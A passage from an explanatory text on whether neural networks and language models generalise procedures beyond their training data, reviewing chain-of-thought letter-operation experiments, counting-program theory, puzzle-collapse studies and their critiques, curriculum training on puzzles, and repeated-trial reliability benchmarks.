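The improvement from 70% to 24% does not show that the combined network has a correct rule for rings. Ju and colleagues had both networks predict who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. On the ring positions, the mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the combined one, which is close to the error of about 1 from predicting 0, or neither side, for every point. They also did not train a new attacker against the combined network. Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer also looked fairly safe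 against the original attacker until they trained that attacker further.

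## Language models that reason in writing

A language model can overcome the limit of a transformer's fixed number of layers by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each step becomes input for the next, so the model can in principle repeat an operation as often as a problem requires, as the networks that learned to sort do. But it may still apply a procedure correctly only in cases that resemble its training data, as small models trained on narrow data mostly do. The evidence on large models is more mixed, and some of it concerns models that newer ones have replaced.

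### Two operations on four letters

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch to apply two operations to strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, continuing from A after Z. F2 moves the first letter to the end. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the string after the first operation before it gives its answer. For the string APPL, the four possible problems are:

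| Operations | Written step | Answer | In training |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1, then F2 | NCCY | CCYN | yes |
| F2, then F1 | PPLA | CCYN | yes |
| F2, then F2 | PPLA | PLAP | yes |
| F1, then F1 | NCCY | APPL | no |

The models got 100% of problems right on familiar combinations but only 0.01% on F1 followed by F1, where the written step was still always correct. In one example, a model trained only on F1 followed by F2 had to apply F1 twice to HUSP. It correctly wrote UHFC, but then applied F2 and answered HFCU instead of applying F1 again to get HUSP.

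Even the 0.01% was a coincidence that Zhao and colleagues traced to strings like ANAN, which F1 and F2 both turn into NANA. F1 and F2 give the same result for only 26 of the 456,976 four-letter strings, one for each possible first letter. A model that always applied F2 second would get 0.006% right, which rounds to 0.01%.

In the training data, only F2 followed F1, so the rule "after F1, apply F2" fits every training example, just as "write the carry" fitted all of Shintani's two-digit sums. Ten operations would give 100 ordered pairs, and in a training set with 90 of them, each operation would follow many others. That would allow a fairer test of whether models can recombine operations they have learned.

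The researchers also tried an operation F3, which reverses the string. A model trained on every pairing of F2 and F3 except F3 followed by F3 got 9.2% of the problems with that missing pairing right. Always applying F2 second would have given 3.8%, because F2 and F3 agree on one string in 26, so the model did slightly better than it would have by copying a familiar pattern.

Models also sometimes gave correct answers with incorrect written steps. Models trained only on F1 followed by F2 got every answer right on F2 followed by F1, because the order doesn't affect the result. But all their written steps were wrong, since they still applied F1 first. With F2 and F3, where the order matters, models trained on one order got nothing right on the other.

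Fine-tuning repaired the failures quickly, generally with about 15 examples of the new combination per 100,000. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar cases. But so few examples could hardly have taught a model the answers to hundreds of thousands of strings individually. The model probably reused operations it already knew and learned when to apply them.

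Changes in length caused similar failures. Models trained on four-letter strings got no strings of three or five letters right, and they tended to keep to four letters. Models trained only on problems with two operations failed on problems with one or three. The results were much the same for models with from 62,000 to 3 billion weights.

The researchers also fine-tuned two existing language models on this kind of data. On the new combination, LLaMA3-8B got 8.5% right and Qwen3-14B got 0.01%. These results are limited evidence of how the two models normally reason, because the fine-tuning used about three million examples of one narrow task, which could easily override their broader habits.

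### An error bound that allows any result

Zhao and colleagues support their experiments with a mathematical limit on the error under a test distribution Q, for a model trained on n examples from P:

error under Q ≤ training error + 2B · TV(P, Q) + B · √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

Here B is the largest possible loss, and the bound is supposed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of examples. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

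A test on a new combination of operations has no overlap with the training data, so the total variation distance (TV) is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound gives no information about the loss once TV reaches 1/2. The factor of 2 is unnecessary when the loss lies between 0 and B, but even without it the bound is at least B when the distributions do not overlap.

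An upper bound on the error also can't show that the error is large. For a model trained only on F1 followed by F2, the total variation distance (TV) is 1 both for the reversed order and for F1 applied twice, yet the model got every answer right in one case and almost none in the other. The same problem arises with fine-tuning. If 0.015% of the training examples show the new combination, TV falls only from 1 to 0.99985 and the bound barely changes, but the model's accuracy recovers.

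The last term is separately flawed because it is valid only for a network chosen before the n examples are drawn, so it does not account for memorisation. Zhao and colleagues also derive an exponential fall in accuracy as problems contain more unfamiliar parts, but they assume that each unfamiliar part independently multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1. The evidence that these models are fragile therefore comes from the experiments rather than the theory.

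### Which written steps extend to longer inputs

In April 2026, Kraus and colleagues published a more useful theory of which written steps a model can continue correctly on longer inputs, using C-RASP, the language of counting programs. They proved that, with a fixed set of symbols, such steps can solve only problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. They also proved that this limit disappears if the set of symbols grows with the input and the steps have the right format.

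The format has to avoid two things that transformers do not reliably extend to longer inputs, which are copying arbitrary strings and finding the latest value of something that has changed several times. Suppose a variable starts at 0 and the model writes down each new value. The records 1, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1 contain the same number of each symbol, but the latest value is 0 in one and 1 in the other. A program that only counts cannot tell them apart. The researchers therefore have the model record each change together with the old value, as in 0→1, 1→0, 0→1. Counting is now enough, because the variable has the value v exactly when

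(times it started at v or changed to v) − (times it changed from v) = 1

In this record the variable changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so its value is 1. To help with copying, the researchers give each position in the input its own marker, so the model can find a position by matching markers even when a symbol repeats. With both techniques, the idealised learner from the earlier theory eventually generalises on any computation a computer program can carry out. The number of written symbols grows in proportion to the program's running time.

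A model can compute parity with a suitable format and no extra markers. For the input 1101, it writes E, O, E, O, where E stands for "even" and O for "odd". It stops when it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input, and the last letter is the answer. Each step requires only the previous letter and a comparison of these two counts.

Kraus and colleagues trained transformers with 25 million weights on inputs of length up to 30. With the new format, the transformers remained accurate on parity up to length 60, but they failed with an ordinary format. On a task that tracks five objects through a series of rearrangements, they performed well up to 1.7 times the training length when the format included markers, and better still when it also recorded changes. These results come from the three best runs for each format, chosen partly by their accuracy on longer inputs. Three existing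 models with 7 to 70 billion weights also generally did better on long inputs when the examples in the prompt used numbers as markers.

For problems that fixed-depth circuits can't solve, the limit with a fixed set of symbols means only that the guarantee fails for at least one way of scaling the test length with the training length. Real models also have a limited input length, so a finite set of markers can be enough.

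### Collapse on long puzzles

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), an early challenge to the reasoning of large models, changed the names and numbers in school maths problems and found that accuracy fell. Zhao and colleagues cite it among studies in which changes as slight as adding an irrelevant phrase greatly reduced the performance of the best models of the time. Several of the same researchers, at Apple, then tested models on puzzles of adjustable size in *The Illusion of Thinking*.

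Apple's researchers tested reasoning models from 2025, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect on the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, but the models' accuracy collapsed from about eight disks. As the puzzles approached that point, the models began to write less, although most had plenty of their 64,000-token limit left. Putting the full solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers found this surprising, since following a method should be easier than finding one. But the puzzle is so well known that the models probably knew the method already, in which case they had trouble carrying it out.

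A small error rate could produce such a collapse. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* calculates that a model with 99.99% accuracy per token would complete 10,000 tokens without a mistake less than 37% of the time, if it cannot correct itself. If a model had a 1% chance of error on each move, it would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks (31 moves), 8% with eight disks (255 moves) and 0.003% with ten (1,023 moves). The success rate falls steeply because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even though the chance of error on each move stays the same.

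A constant error rate doesn't fit all the evidence, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with ten. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant rate fits poorly on repetitive tasks. They propose that a model follows the right algorithm with slightly wrong attention weights, and that the resulting errors add up until they pass a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise level r and the number of directions in which errors can push the output. With two directions it becomes

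accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r · c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400.

The researchers tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results very well but failed completely on one task. They offer the formula as an alternative to the view that reasoning collapses. In their account, the model has the right procedure but imprecise weights, like the leaky counters of Lan and colleagues. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit well even if this explanation is wrong. Raju and Netrapalli also saw signs that models use inconsistent methods in arithmetic.

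Part of the original result came from a mistake in the test. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there. Apple's researchers used a three-person boat for larger groups, but *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* points out that six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that size, so models had scored zero on impossible problems.

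Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles and ten attempts at each. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four. This version can be solved by a simple routine in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeated until everyone is across. The routine takes 197 trips and never separates a pair. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where no such simple routine works. Its success on the large puzzles shows that it could repeat a short routine for about 200 steps, but doesn't show that it was good at searching for a solution.

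To remove the output limit on the Tower of Hanoi, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position reached so far. The model still failed consistently with about eight disks or more, so the output limit can't fully explain the failures. Two copies of the model working together in a dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth without progress. The failures also count somewhat against Raju and Netrapalli's account, since short prompts should reduce errors that build up over a long text, although a wrong move at any stage still ruined the attempt.

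### Training on puzzles of increasing difficulty

Reasoning models learn partly from problems whose answers a program can check. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem several times, and training favours the attempts that do better than average. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem. A fixed set of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves.

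Faro, Bogunovic and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Learning*, instead generate new puzzles during training. In one task, the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. A level specifies how many numbers there are, how large they can be and which operations are allowed. To choose levels, the researchers calculate a score for each puzzle:

score = 1 − (share of attempts that succeed), if at least one attempt succeeds

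score = 0, if none does

A puzzle that the model solves in two of eight attempts scores 0.75, while one that it always or never solves scores 0. Training concentrates on levels with high average scores, makes small changes to them and sometimes includes random levels.

Across five kinds of task and three model families, this method outperformed training on a fixed set of puzzles. Its advantage was greatest in long training runs. On a task called DICE, it scored 71.8, compared with 33.3 for a baseline that had stopped improving.

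The test used levels that the model had not trained on, so some of what it learned carried over to new settings. But those levels covered the same overall range as the training levels and were not specifically harder. The test is closer to Raventós and colleagues' new regression tasks, which lay among the training tasks, than to a test of length generalisation. The test also can't show that training on easy puzzles would be enough, since the method adds harder ones as soon as the model can sometimes solve them. A test of that would cap the difficulty during training and then use puzzles well above the cap.

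### Right once and right every time

Current models can usually answer simple questions, but they do not get them right every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 groups, each with an original and three close variants. Every model answered every question six times without tools. The researchers used these answers to estimate how often a model would be right four times out of four on one question, and 16 times out of 16 on a whole group. The table gives the results for the five best models as percentages.

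| Model | Single try | One question, four tries | Whole group, 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 95.8 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 95.6 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 94.9 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 93.8 | 80.5 |

The last column averages 86%. If errors occurred at random, a model with about 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only about 60% of the time. The actual rates are higher because errors cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scores nearly the same with one try as with four, so when it gets a question wrong, it usually gets it wrong every time.

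A missing skill would normally affect all four question variants in a group, but failing one only weakly predicted failing the others. Different models also tended to fail on the same variant. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Something about that variant seems to have caused the failures.

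A language model that classified the wrong answers attributed about 73% of them to errors in visual perception, mainly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. A different model put the share at 72%. A model that detects only five of six mugs will give a wrong answer even if it counts correctly. Written reasoning does little to correct such errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning by Gemini 4 Carbon, its score for whole groups fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

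About 8% of wrong answers look more like overfitting to a distribution. In these, the model accepted a false premise or answered the familiar version of a question, for example by giving the standard solution to a riddle whose key condition had changed. On the mathematical and algorithmic questions, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% for whole groups.

These scores understate how reliable the models are on ordinary easy questions, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong. People answering the original questions once, without tools, were right 90.8% of the time, but nobody tested them on repeated tries and variants. The variants also can't show whether a model has memorised a published problem, as those in *GSM-Symbolic* could, because the original questions were new too.

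Kelly and colleagues contrast such errors with the mathematics of 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Levent Alpöge released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Models contributed to both. The proofs were not in any training data, so the models had to combine familiar kinds of steps in new ways. However, only one attempt at a proof needs to succeed, and a proof checker can reject the attempts that fail, so models can find proofs without having a procedure that is right on every input.

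The proofs are also a reason not to assume that frontier models share the limits found in the letter experiments. Zhao and colleagues' models had seen only three combinations of two operations, while frontier models train on text that combines far more operations in far more ways. More varied training data can change the kind of rule a network learns, as it did when Raventós and colleagues increased the number of regression tasks. Larger models did no better in the letter experiments, but they had trained on the same narrow data. Researchers have to test each frontier model for a similar gap, because the result depends on its training.
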